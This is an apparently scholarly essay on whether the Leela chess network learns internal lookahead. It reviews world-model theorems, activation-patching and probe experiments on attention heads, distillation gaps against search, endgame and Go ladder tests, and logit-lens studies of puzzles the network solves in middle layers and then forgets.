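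### The internal model principle

One of them comes from control theory, the study of devices such as thermostats and autopilots that keep some quantity at a desired level. In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, Francis and Wonham (1975) proved that a regulator needs feedback of the quantity it regulates if it is to keep working when the parameters of the system change slightly. It also needs a model, inside the feedback loop, of the dynamics of the outside signals it has to follow or counteract.

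Cruise control is a simple case. Let $e$ be the gap between the set speed and the actual speed, and $u$ the throttle. If the throttle is proportional to the gap, $u = ke$, the car can't hold its speed on a hill, because the extra throttle it needs requires a gap. The standard remedy is an integrator, which changes the throttle at a rate proportional to the gap:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = k e.$$

When the gap reaches zero, the throttle stays at the level the hill requires, even if the car is carrying a heavier load than expected. The slope is a constant disturbance, so its rate of change is zero, and when there is no gap, the throttle's rate of change is zero too. This shared equation is the principle's internal model.

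Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, later stated the idea without any differential equations. Let $x$ be the state of the whole system, $\alpha$ the rule that takes it one step forward, and $\gamma(x)$ the part of the state that belongs to the controller. While regulation is perfect, the controller has a rule $\alpha_C$ of its own such that

$$\alpha_C(\gamma(x)) = \gamma(\alpha(x)),$$

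and each state of the outside world corresponds to a different state of the controller. An observer could therefore follow the outside world by watching only the controller. The result requires the controller to run on its own whenever the error is zero, and its states over time to reveal which state the outside world started in. An online explanation, *The Internal Model Principle*, calls these assumptions "pretty strong", and with them in place the conclusion is less surprising than it sounds.

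It is also debatable whether "model" is the right word for the result. Thobani objects in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that the definition is loose enough to cover systems with no internal model. A model should make predictions that represent something in the outside world and that the agent can use. The integrator in the cruise control hardly meets that standard.

For the chess question, the more important limitation is that the principle covers only what a good controller contains. An engineer can install the integrator by hand, and Wonham lists adaptation and learning among the issues that remain open. The principle also barely applies to Leela's network, which has no steady level to maintain. When the network plays from the current board alone, it keeps no internal state between moves that could change in step with the game.

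### The theorem on general agents

*General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind, comes much closer to the ordinary sense of a world model. It defines a world model as an approximation of the transition probabilities, which give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see the current state, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the transition probabilities never change.

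The agent receives a goal along with its observations and chooses its actions accordingly. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. The greatest number of subgoals in a sequence is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. Its policy then determines each transition probability $P$ to within

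$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of depth 50 and 0.03 for goals of depth 500.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's attempts to open a door succeed with some unknown probability. An observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways: by succeeding at most $r$ times in 100 tries, or by succeeding more than $r$ times. The robot's first action commits it to one of them. If the door opens 70% of the time, a competent robot will bet on "more than $r$" when $r$ is 50 and on "at most $r$" when $r$ is 90, and it will switch at around 70. By varying $r$, the observer can find the probability without looking inside the robot.

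Richens and colleagues state that the result holds "regardless of the details of its training and architecture". They also say it proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the full state. In its proof, an optimal agent chooses the more likely bet with its first action and then acts randomly. The agent has to get the probabilities right to choose the bet, but it does no planning afterwards.

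The theorem gives no such guarantee for agents with short horizons. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals must be met immediately after its first action can be optimal even if its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. This exception doesn't cover chess networks because, although they choose one move at a time, the goal they are trained for, winning the game, usually lies many moves ahead.

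Having a single goal is a bigger problem. Richens and colleagues note that fully determining the transition probabilities requires the optimal policy for several goals. With only one, the guarantee covers something like the partial information that Harwood and colleagues calculated. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxes the theorem differently, requiring good performance only on average across the goals rather than on each one. But he adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) likewise derives only a partial world model from competence at a narrower set of tasks.

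### Whether a chess network meets the conditions

Chess satisfies some of the theorem's conditions. It has finitely many positions, and the rules never change. They also involve no chance, so $P$ is always 0 or 1 and the error bound is zero. If a chess agent met all the conditions, its policy would determine the rules exactly.

Other conditions don't hold either, though some of these problems are easy to fix. Pawns don't move backwards and captured pieces don't return, so most positions can't be reached again within a game, but counting the start of a new game as a transition would largely solve this. If the opponent is part of the environment, its replies must follow fixed probabilities. This assumption is reasonable for an opponent that has finished training, but not for self-play during training, where the opponent keeps improving.

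There is no similar fix for the requirement of many goals, because Leela's network takes a position as input and can't be given a different goal, such as bringing a knight to a1 and back 50 times or losing as quickly as possible. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to it, however well it plays. The network might still contain a detailed world model, but the evidence for that has to come from its activations.

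### Claims that depend on the training

All these results are about what an agent contains if it performs well, so the source of its training targets makes no difference to them. If Leela's network did satisfy the theorem's conditions, it would contain a world model whether it had learned from search targets, its own defeats or a book.

Richens and colleagues suggest that world models could emerge through training because agents have to learn one to do well across a variety of tasks. This argument assumes that training produces competence and that competence requires a world model, but their theorem supports only the second claim. Whether a particular kind of training produces the required competence is an empirical question. AlphaZero's success is weak evidence that trial and error can do so without a simulator, because AlphaZero had one.

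The theorem also falls short of establishing lookahead because it doesn't cover the agent's inner workings. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* describes a stronger result that some researchers hope to prove, which is that a system that steers distant parts of the world into a narrow range of states very probably has both an internal world model and a search process. The post reports that no one had yet proved it. Even such a theorem would assume the steering and would not show which kinds of training produce it.

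Jenner and colleagues call their finding about Leela an existence proof of learned lookahead. If the evidence holds up, that description is fair whatever the source of the training targets, because it requires only that gradient descent can find such a mechanism and that a 15-layer network can hold it. Jenner's post also gives a more ambitious motive for the project, which was to find out whether learned search "happens naturally". The answer depends on which training pressures count as natural, since Leela's network was trained to predict the results of a search. If the speed-up explanation is correct, training on search results changed only how long the learning took, and Leela is still good evidence about learning by trial and error. If the search-led explanation is correct, the findings apply to networks that learn to predict a planner's output, and a planner like AlphaZero's needs an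 accurate simulator of its environment.

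## Lookahead found inside Leela's network

Jenner and colleagues tested for learned lookahead in Leela using a narrow set of positions where simple rules of thumb fail. They did not expect the network to look ahead in every position. Human players settle many positions by general judgement and calculate only when the tactics require it, and a network might do the same.

### Choosing the puzzles

The team started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, a chess website that extracts them automatically from human games. Each puzzle has one winning move and comes with the best line of play for both sides, at least three plies long. The team filtered the puzzles using a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters compared with T82's 109 million. They discarded a puzzle if the small network gave more than 10% probability to any move the solver has to find, or if T82 gave any of those moves less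 than 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because otherwise there might be several plausible third moves and the team wouldn't know which one to look for inside T82. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, passed.

The results apply to that 2.5%. Jenner said in the comments under his post that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, and that a lot of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones. The filter also left a high proportion of sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, including the knight puzzle, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that just moved there, compared with 47% before filtering.

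The small network also helped choose the corrupted boards for activation patching. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred altered boards by adding or removing a pawn, or by moving a single other piece. It kept those that cut T82's probability for the original best move below 10% but hardly lowered the small network's probability for that move. Of these, it chose the one that changed the small network's output least. Patching with such boards isolates information that T82 uses and the small network does not.

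### The square of the third move

In the knight puzzle, the program made its change on h6. That square lies between h4 and the black king, so a pawn there would block the rook's check. Jenner and colleagues then patched one square in one layer at a time. Patching h6 had the largest effect in the early layers, h4 became important in the middle layers, and g6 had the largest effect in the late layers.

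The beginning and end of this sequence are unsurprising, because the two boards differ only on h6 and the policy head calculates a move's score from the final activations at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. But nothing in the network's design gives h4, the square a white rook will reach two plies later, a special role halfway through.

The same order held on average across the whole set. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The team also measured the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the corrupted square and the targets of the first and third moves. These maxima averaged 0.55. This is a strict comparison because it uses the most important of the 61 squares in each puzzle.

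The squares involved in the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues weren't sure why, but suggested that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, and that hiding it doesn't make the first move look any worse. If the network lost the information that a pawn can take the knight, for example, the knight move would only look safer.

The effects also varied a lot between puzzles, which the averages don't show. Jenner told Filan that the effects tended to be large where they appeared, but that some puzzles showed none. The team could explain many of those cases individually, though Jenner admitted that this perhaps shouldn't convince readers.

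### Heads that carry information between moves

If the third move influences the choice of the first, information has to get from h4 to g6. In a transformer, attention heads move this information. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much information passes from the second square to the first. With 64 squares, each head has 4,096 such weights, and T82 has 360 heads. When the team patched the output of one head at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other.

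In about 30% of the puzzles, L12H12's largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. In the knight puzzle, this is the connection from h4 to g6. Setting that single weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to about 18% or lower. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero instead had a much smaller effect. This fits the patching results, where importance shifts from the third move's square to the first move's square at about layer 12.

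L12H12 seems to do this mainly in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move. When the reply lands on a different square, the other 4,095 weights together matter more than the single one, and the head as a whole matters much less. A mechanism used mostly for sacrifices and recaptures is some way from the general end of Jenner's continuum between pattern recognition and a general algorithm.

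Other heads appear to compute the consequences of the third move. By inspecting examples, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, 27 that follow a bishop and 29 that follow a rook. If the third move will put a rook on h4, the rook heads could carry information about what a rook there would attack. To test this, they blocked all information leaving the third move's target square through the heads for the relevant piece, except to the square the piece comes from, so that the network could still process the move itself but not its consequences. They used only puzzles in which the best line continues after the third move, which excludes the knight puzzle.

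In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces or the information from a random square had little effect. This experiment is the hardest to explain by features of the current board alone, because the piece whose attacks seem to matter has not yet arrived on the square. Still, a network with a stored pattern might use some of the same connections, for example to check whether a file is open.

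### Reading the third move from the activations

For their probe, Jenner and colleagues borrowed the structure of L12H12. Instead of reading one list of activations, it compares two squares. Let $t_1$ be the first move's target square, $y$ a candidate for the third move's target square, and $h$ the activations at a square. The probe's score for $y$ is

$$(U h_y)^\top (V h_{t_1}) + c,$$

where $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices that reduce 768 activations to 32 numbers, and $c$ is a learned constant. In the knight puzzle, the probe receives the activations at g6 and has to find the square whose activations match them best, which should be h4. A second probe of the same form predicts which square the piece comes from.

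The team trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Applied after layer 12, it correctly predicted the third move's target square 92% of the time. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights was right 15% of the time, so most of the first probe's accuracy depends on what the network learned.

The probe and the interventions remain separate pieces of evidence. In the interview with Filan, Jenner said that removing the direction the probe had found often harmed the network's play, but that arbitrary changes to the activations did similar harm. The team also had no result showing that writing a different future move into the activations made the network change its first move to fit. Such a result would be more convincing than the effect of damaging activations on the right square, which can show only that the network depends on something there.

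Sandmann and colleagues found similar patterns when they repeated all three kinds of experiment on 8,648 puzzles that T82 solves in its middle layers and then gets wrong, although the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. This check matters because requiring T82 to solve every puzzle might have made the effects look more typical than they are.

### Looking further ahead and along two lines

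Cruz studied the same network and asked whether it represents moves beyond the third. The player solving the puzzle also makes the fifth and seventh moves. Cruz sorted the puzzles using a code that shows which moves land on the same square. The knight puzzle is 112 because the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. In a 123 puzzle, all three land on different squares.

The effects of patching depend strongly on the puzzle's code. L12H12 stands out in 112 puzzles and plays a weaker role elsewhere. In 123 puzzles, no single head has a strong effect. For longer lines, patching the fifth move's square has a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, a moderate one in 11234 puzzles, and hardly any in 11233 puzzles. In 11223 puzzles, the opponent recaptures on the square of the third move, just as the pawn recaptures on g6 in the knight puzzle, so moves three to five have the same form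 as moves one to three in that puzzle.

Cruz concludes that the network uses similar mechanisms at different depths. This counts against the narrowest version of the pattern explanation, in which the network stores a separate rule for each arrangement of pieces and each depth. But there is still some specialisation. Head L12H12 is more important when the line ends in checkmate, while head L12H17 is more active when it does not.

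The evidence is weak for the seventh move. Cruz collected 2,200 puzzles of that length, using looser filters because such puzzles were scarce, and found that patching the seventh move's square had a small effect. A probe predicted that square only slightly better than a probe on a random network. The claim that the network processes information "up to seven moves ahead" is therefore true only in a weak sense. The claim also counts plies and includes the move the network is about to make, so the seventh move comes six plies after that one.

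Cruz's probes could also decode the opponent's moves, although patching the squares of those moves had little effect. The network seems to encode the moves without depending on the information about them at any one square.

Jenner and colleagues had examined only one line in each puzzle, which left open whether the network compares lines. To study this, Cruz selected puzzles with two candidate lines. T82 had to give each of the two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and at least 70% to the reply and the third move in each line. The important squares had to differ between the two lines, and the solution could not end in checkmate. About 600 of more than four million Lichess puzzles qualified.

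Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers several lines. It is good evidence that information about both lines affects the output, but weaker evidence that the network compares them. The move probabilities must sum to 1, so when two moves share most of the probability, lowering one tends to raise the other. A network could score each move using only that move's line, and the scores might affect each other only in the final output. That process would cover two lines to a depth of three plies, and whether it would count as internal search is partly a matter of definition.

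Jenner described to Filan an informal check that tests the comparison more directly. In positions with two ways to start a winning attack, the team interfered with one of them, and the network's estimate of its winning chances stayed high. When they interfered with both, the estimate fell by more than the two separate effects combined, as one would expect if the network treats either line as sufficient to win. But the team tried this on only a few puzzles and never turned it into a full experiment.

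Cruz also built some positions by hand in which either of two first moves leads to mate in two. In one simple example, the network chose neither move, although L12H12 weakly linked the right squares in both lines. Cruz suggests that such positions may never have appeared in training, because the Lichess collection contains none. But Lichess selects puzzles with a single winning move, so their absence there is weak evidence of how often they occur in games. The failure is still some evidence against the idea that the network has a dependable procedure for following forced lines.

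### Pathways for candidate moves in BT4

These experiments all use T82 and test squares and heads that the researchers had singled out. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the later BT4 network and tried to follow its computation from input to output. BT4 also has 15 layers, but they are wider and have 32 heads each.

Single neurons in such a network are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for each part of each layer. Each substitute reproduces that part's output from a dictionary of 16,384 features, of which only 30 can be active on a square at once. Many features have a recognisable meaning. One is active on squares that an enemy rook protects along its rank, and another on squares that the player's own bishop can reach.

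To find the pathway behind a move, the researchers removed the active features one at a time and measured how the move's probability changed. In their case studies, they kept the 200 most influential features and linked two features if removing the earlier one changed the later one by more than a tenth.

One of their examples is a mate in two with the same knight sacrifice on g6 and rook mate on h4. The pathway for the knight move includes features for the black pawn's defence of g6 and a group of features on h4 for the rook's attack. Features in the last layers carry this information from h4 to g6. This matches the account by Jenner and colleagues, but it comes from a different network and was found with a method that did not start from the future move's square.

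Lin and colleagues then compared the pathways for the network's top two moves across many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and calculated the fraction of the combined set that both moves shared. Features chosen at random would overlap by 0.17%.

| Positions | Average overlap |
| --- | --- |
| All | 7.05% |
| One move clearly preferred | 1.63% |
| Two moves nearly tied | 8.39% |
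| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% |

The pathways also have little effect on each other. In positions with a clear favourite, removing one feature changed later features on the same pathway by an average of 67%, but those on the other pathway by only about 2%.

Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. The results support the idea that BT4 assesses candidate moves in parallel, but they don't show that it follows a line of play from each one. Lin and colleagues recognise that the policy head already encourages the network to keep these calculations separate, because it scores each move from its own pair of squares. A network that matched each candidate move against a separate stored pattern could have equally separate pathways.

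The main case study is a position that the network gets wrong. White can checkmate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8% and gives 35.8% to a pawn capture that isn't mate. Its pathway for the queen move represents relevant facts, including that White's bishop supports the queen on h7 and that a black rook does not defend that square. When the experimenters copied the feature for the rook's protection onto h7, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3%.

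White's own pawn on g2 seems to cause the mistake, though it has nothing to do with the mate. Removing the pawn from the board raised the probability of checkmate to 91.7%, and removing only the feature that detects the pawn raised it to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues trace the error to an overemphasis on defence. A program that tried the queen move and applied the rules would find the mate regardless of the g2 pawn, but in this position BT4 seems to weigh the mate against other considerations. Such failures are rare, though, as BT4 solves 99.6% of one-move mates in a sample of 20,000 puzzles.

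In some layers, the substitutes miss a substantial part of the original output, explaining as little as roughly 60% of its variance. The feature names are also approximate. For example, one feature is described as marking squares where the player's queen or rook can give mate, but that description fits 64.5% of the sampled cases. The study covers a single network, and its account of what the pathways mean rests on a handful of positions.

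### Patterns that span several moves

The commenter who suggested that pattern recognition could explain the knight sacrifice thought that experiments of this kind could not rule it out, even in principle, because a stored pattern would also depend on h4. This argument applies to both the probe and the interventions.

Jenner replied that the attention heads, and arguably the probe, point to mechanisms that the network uses across a broad range of positions. Cruz's later finding that similar mechanisms recur at different depths supports this. The commenter accepted that a network might have general circuits for questions such as whether a bishop can reach a square, but kept success with unfamiliar combinations as the criterion. None of the three studies tested that by removing a tactic from the training data.

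The commenter later tried a different test using both of Leela's heads. When the network plays the first move of a winning combination, its value head should also predict a win if the network chose the move because it found the win, but may not if it chose the move because such moves are good in similar positions.

For this test, the commenter collected 193,704 composed chess problems from the website of a German association for chess composition. Composed positions look unlike those in ordinary games, and composers usually make the solution hard to guess. The commenter excluded many problems because they use invented rules or because a chess engine could not confirm the solution. Others were excluded because White wins easily anyway and the challenge is to find the fastest mate, which Leela was not trained to do. That left 1,895 problems with a single winning move.

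Leela's network found the first move in just over half of the mate problems. The value head gave White an average winning chance of about 40% in the problems the network solved, regardless of the mate's length, and about 30% in those it failed. When White was far behind in material, the estimate dropped towards zero even if the network had chosen the winning move. The commenter concluded that the network relies mostly on pattern recognition, perhaps with occasional lookahead, and considered deliberate calculation ruled out as a substantial source of its strength.

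Jenner's main reply was that the problems were too hard to be informative. In many of them, the network probably found the first move because it looked natural, without understanding why it wins. A low estimate from the value head is then expected, and the test provides little evidence about positions where the network does find the win. Jenner's own puzzles guard against lucky guesses because they are limited to ones where the small network fails to find the moves. The commenter had considered such a filter but feared the opposite complaint, that the problems had been chosen because transformers are bad at them.

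The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't fully explain the result. If the network had found the win in a quarter of the solved problems and guessed in the rest, estimates of 70% when it found the win and 30% when it guessed would average 40%. However, the commenter also compared the full spread of estimates and saw little difference between solved and unsolved problems. So either the network solved few of the problems by finding the win, or finding it hardly affected the value head.

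The second possibility does not fit the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used. In an appendix, they repeated their interventions but measured the estimated chance of winning instead of the probability of the correct move, and the results were much the same. Disabling L12H12, for example, lowered the log odds of a win by 0.49, about as much as it lowered those of the correct move. Information about the third move therefore does reach the value head in these tactical puzzles. The commenter's result most likely means that the network looks ahead, but seldom far enough to solve composed problems.

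In the same test, Leela solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, although a player who calculates should find the longer ones harder. The commenter took this as a sign of pattern recognition, and suggested that composers of short problems have to make the first move surprising. If that is right, the length of a composed problem is a poor measure of how much lookahead it requires. On ordinary Lichess puzzles, Lin and colleagues found the opposite trend in BT4, whose accuracy falls from 99.6% for mates in one to 89.0% for mates in three and 70.7% for mates in five. Lookahead with a limited range would produce this decline, but so would reliance on patterns, because longer combinations are rarer and more varied.

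By the end of the exchange, the two sides were closer than their titles suggest. Jenner thought it plausible that lookahead explains only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns, but rejected the phrase "ruled out" and the idea of a turning point. The commenter thought that a network that really learns to search should at some stage discard much of its stored knowledge, because a general algorithm would make it unnecessary. Jenner pictured a range from a table of memorised positions to an exhaustive search without any rules of thumb, with Leela far from both ends.

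The commenter also suggested retraining the network on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. Learned patterns about good moves would be useless there, but a general ability to follow moves would carry over. Jenner expected Leela to learn the task faster than a new network would, but mostly for reasons closer to pattern recognition. Neither could name an experiment on which their predictions clearly differed.

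On the broad definition used here, the experiments establish lookahead in many tactical puzzles, but not a general procedure that would work for any forced line. The commenter's objection is valid against that stronger claim, but Jenner and colleagues did not make it. Cruz also says that the experiments cannot definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### What the experiments can say about origin

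The comparison with a random network controls only for what the probe can do by itself. Because the random network had no training, the comparison cannot show which part of T82's training mattered. Search targets, game results or any other signal that produced an equally strong player might have had the same effect.

The small network that filtered the puzzles does not provide a comparison of training methods either, because it is another Leela network and the team used it to exclude simple tactics. The filter may favour positions where search targets are especially useful. It selects moves that have low probability under a weak policy network but win by force within a few plies, and a tree search is good at correcting that kind of error.

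None of the three studies compares a Leela network with an equally strong network trained without search. T82 learned from an earlier network's searches, and Lin and colleagues describe BT4 as produced by AlphaZero's method of self-play with tree search. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) starts from a more recent Leela network, which also learned from a search's visit counts.

Jenner and colleagues say that their network learned lookahead "in the wild", meaning that nobody trained it specifically to demonstrate such a mechanism. That is correct, and it is compatible with training on search results. They called the findings an existence proof in the first version of their paper and "clear evidence" in the published version. They do not claim in either version that Leela looks ahead in every position, that it compares several lines, or that the findings carry over directly to language models.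 They also say that they lack a precise account of the algorithm and that chess may favour lookahead unusually strongly. They do not ask whether the network would have learned lookahead without search targets.

Cruz goes a little further and writes that specialised components for lookahead emerged through training "without explicit programming". That is true of the attention head L12H12, but the network's training targets came from a tree search that programmers designed to look ahead.

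## How closely the network reproduces its teacher

Leela's network was trained on targets supplied by a search, its teacher. If the network had only memorized the search's answers, it would play the search's moves in familiar positions and make mistakes in positions with few similar training examples. Researchers can test this by running the network and a search on the same positions.

### The gap in playing strength

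The simplest test is to switch off the search and see how much weaker the program becomes. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) did this for AlphaZero and Leela in a tournament that also included their own networks. They measured strength in Elo points, the chess rating scale on which a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent can expect to score about 91% of the available points.

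| Network | Rating without search | Rating of the search program | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero, policy head | 1777 | 2470 | 693 |
| Leela, policy head | 2292 | 2858 | 566 |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish | 2299 | 2711 | 412 |

For AlphaZero and Leela, the search program is the same network with 400 simulations per move. The transformer in the last row learned instead from Stockfish's evaluations, without any self-play. Stockfish is a conventional engine that searches with a small, fast evaluation network.

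Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games between human players on Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds each. This produced 15.3 billion moves, each with an estimated chance of winning. A transformer with 16 layers and 270 million parameters learned to predict these estimates. To choose a move, a program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest prediction. The network influenced neither the positions nor the labels, so its training was distillation without trial and error.

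The transformer reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, while its teacher, Stockfish, solved 99.8%. Memorised positions can't explain the network's score, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a transformer can learn a good approximation of Stockfish's search algorithm, though perfect distillation remains out of reach. However, their experiments measured only the network's outputs, so they show that it can predict the search results fairly well, but not how it does so.

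One of the network's weaknesses comes from its training labels. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves instead of a score, and the team recorded all such positions as a 100% chance of winning. The labels therefore didn't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five, and the network sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. To fix this, the team had Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves whenever the network gave all five a more than 99% chance of winning. The rating of 2895 thus includes a little help from search in positions that were already won.

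The team also varied the number of layers in a smaller version of the network while keeping the parameter count fixed. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. If the network followed lines of play one ply per layer, accuracy should have kept rising beyond 16 layers. But the deeper networks also had narrower layers, which may have cancelled the benefit.

Later networks have narrowed the gap. Monroe and colleagues rate Leela-CF at 2374 when it plays directly from its policy head, compared with 2299 for the Stockfish-trained transformer on the same scale. Leela-CF uses about 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, and the transformer uses 427 billion. Leela-CF's rating rises to 2466 when a program compares the value head's evaluations of the positions after each legal move. Leela-CF was also trained on search results, so these gains are progress in distillation.

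All these ratings depend on the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) lists ratings against Stockfish of 2505 for the 270-million-parameter transformer and 2584 for the 136-million-parameter version, which reverses their order. *Beyond Search-Imitation* does not call such networks "grandmaster" because the evidence from games against humans consists of online blitz and one five-game exhibition, which BT4 won 5–0 against a player rated about 2100. Full engines are still much stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela with search, though on a different scale.

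A network that copied the search's preferences perfectly might still not be the best player without search. *Beyond Search-Imitation* gives two reasons. Visit shares are only a noisy guide to which move wins most often when no search will follow, and a network playing alone reaches positions that two searching players would have avoided. Some of the gap in strength may therefore come from the choice of training target rather than from poor copying.

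### Endgames and ladders

The rating gap doesn't show whether the network fails because a line is too long or because the position is unusual, and neither do BT4's results on forced mates. Researchers can separate the two causes in endgames with very few pieces, because tablebases give the correct result of every position and the number of plies to mate.

*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) tested two Leela networks on every non-trivial position with three or four pieces. The nine endgames it covered contain about 20.7 million positions. One network came from near the start of a self-play run, and the other was the strongest version from the same run up to May 2021. The researchers counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

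| Network | Mistakes by the policy head alone | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After 60 training updates | 2,062,448 (10%) | 171,949 (0.8%) |
| Strongest version | 47,586 (0.2%) | 714 (0.003%) |

The strongest network without search made about a quarter as many mistakes as the early network with search. The network therefore became more accurate than its early teacher during training, which is what expert iteration should produce. At the end of training, search was still far more accurate than the network alone.

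The search and the policy head also made different kinds of mistakes. With queen against rook, the search failed only in positions where the outcome was many plies away. The policy head failed at short distances too, and its error rate was higher at distances that few positions share. Only 3.4% of positions in this endgame are draws, and the policy head went wrong in 2% of those, compared with 0.15% of the wins. These errors on rare positions fit the pattern explanation, since a network that relied on following lines should have trouble mainly with long ones. However, Haque and colleagues counted how common each distance is in the tablebase and left its frequency in the training games to future work.

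In a few positions, the policy head preferred the correct move when the search did not. In one pawn endgame, pushing the pawn wins and a king move only draws. The policy head gave the pawn move a probability of 35.6% and the king move 34.8%, but the search chose the king move until it had run about 2,700 simulations, because the value head overrated the king move. The policy head's preference was so narrow that it may have been luck.

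The ladder in Go is a purer test of depth. It is a forced sequence in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, threatening capture with each move. The chaser captures the group at the edge of the board unless another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, lies in the path. A program that plays out the moves needs four plies for each diagonal step, whereas a player who knows the pattern can just look along the diagonal.

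*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) examines how Leela Zero, the Go program on which Leela Chess Zero was based, evaluates ladders. Leela Zero's policy head also learned to predict the results of a tree search of up to 1,600 steps per move. On 50 pairs of boards, the network gave the ladder move an average probability of 39.7% without a ladder breaker and 3.4% with one.

Du used patching to find where this difference arises. Leela Zero has 40 layers, each with 256 channels, and a channel holds one number for every point on the board. Du copied the values of a single channel in the first five layers from the run on the board with a breaker into the run on the board without one. This alone produced 79.9% of the drop in log probability. Information can travel at most two points per layer in each direction, and the channel registers the breaker almost as soon as information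 from it can arrive. In Du's example, that information takes at least four layers to arrive, while playing out the ladder as far as the breaker would take more than twenty plies.

The network can hardly be playing out the ladder one ply per layer, so it uses a shortcut that gives much the same answer as the search. It also has separate mechanisms for the four directions in which a ladder can run, which a general procedure for following moves would not need. Du did not work out how the important channel gets its values. A commenter under the post suspected that such networks learn many rules of thumb that fail in rare arrangements, and mentioned positions where Leela Zero fails to detect that a large group is one move from capture.

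Both studies used older networks of a different design from T82, and neither looked for future moves in the activations. Their results are consistent with a network that uses methods that need less computation than its teacher's, agrees with the teacher in common situations and fails more often in rare ones.

### Solutions that the final layer overrides

Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of puzzles in which T82 seems to identify the winning move in a middle layer but then plays a different one. Stored answers can't easily explain this kind of error.

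They found these cases with the logit lens, a technique that extracts a move choice from every layer. Normally the policy head receives only the last layer's activations. The logit lens gives it an earlier layer's activations instead, as if the remaining layers had contributed nothing. T82 rescales its activations after every step, so the researchers kept the rescaling and set only the later layers' contributions to zero. Unlike a probe, the logit lens involves no training, so it can't have learned the solutions itself.

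The readings are good enough to play chess with. In a tournament between the layers, the rating was 351 for the raw input, 993 at layer 5, 1082 at layer 10, 1670 at layer 13 (the second to last, counting from 0) and 2268 for the full network. One puzzle has the same idea as the knight puzzle with colours reversed. Black sacrifices a knight on g3 and mates with a rook on the h-file. The knight move leads at layer 6 with 26.7%, a losing queen check overtakes it at layers 9 and 10, and a quiet rook move leads at layer 12. The knight move leads again at layer 13 and ends with 87.5%.

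In other puzzles, some layer ranks the right move first but the final output does not. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them using the filters of Jenner and colleagues. They also required T82 to give more than 50% probability to each of the solver's later moves once the earlier ones had been played, so the network can handle the rest of the line. Of these puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network instead plays a quiet move, one that is neither a check nor a capture. This also happens in other Leela networks.

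The network still shows the signs of lookahead from Jenner's experiments in these puzzles, and a further test measured how much the middle-layer solution depends on them. The researchers selected 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had an unusually large effect at the third move's square and layer 13 ranked the right move first. They then cut the single connection in head L12H12 that carries information from that square to the first move's target. The right move lost first place in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 connections instead. Cutting the corresponding connection in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds on the dependence, since the information may also travel by other routes. In many of the remaining puzzles, though, the network may have found the move by pattern recognition.

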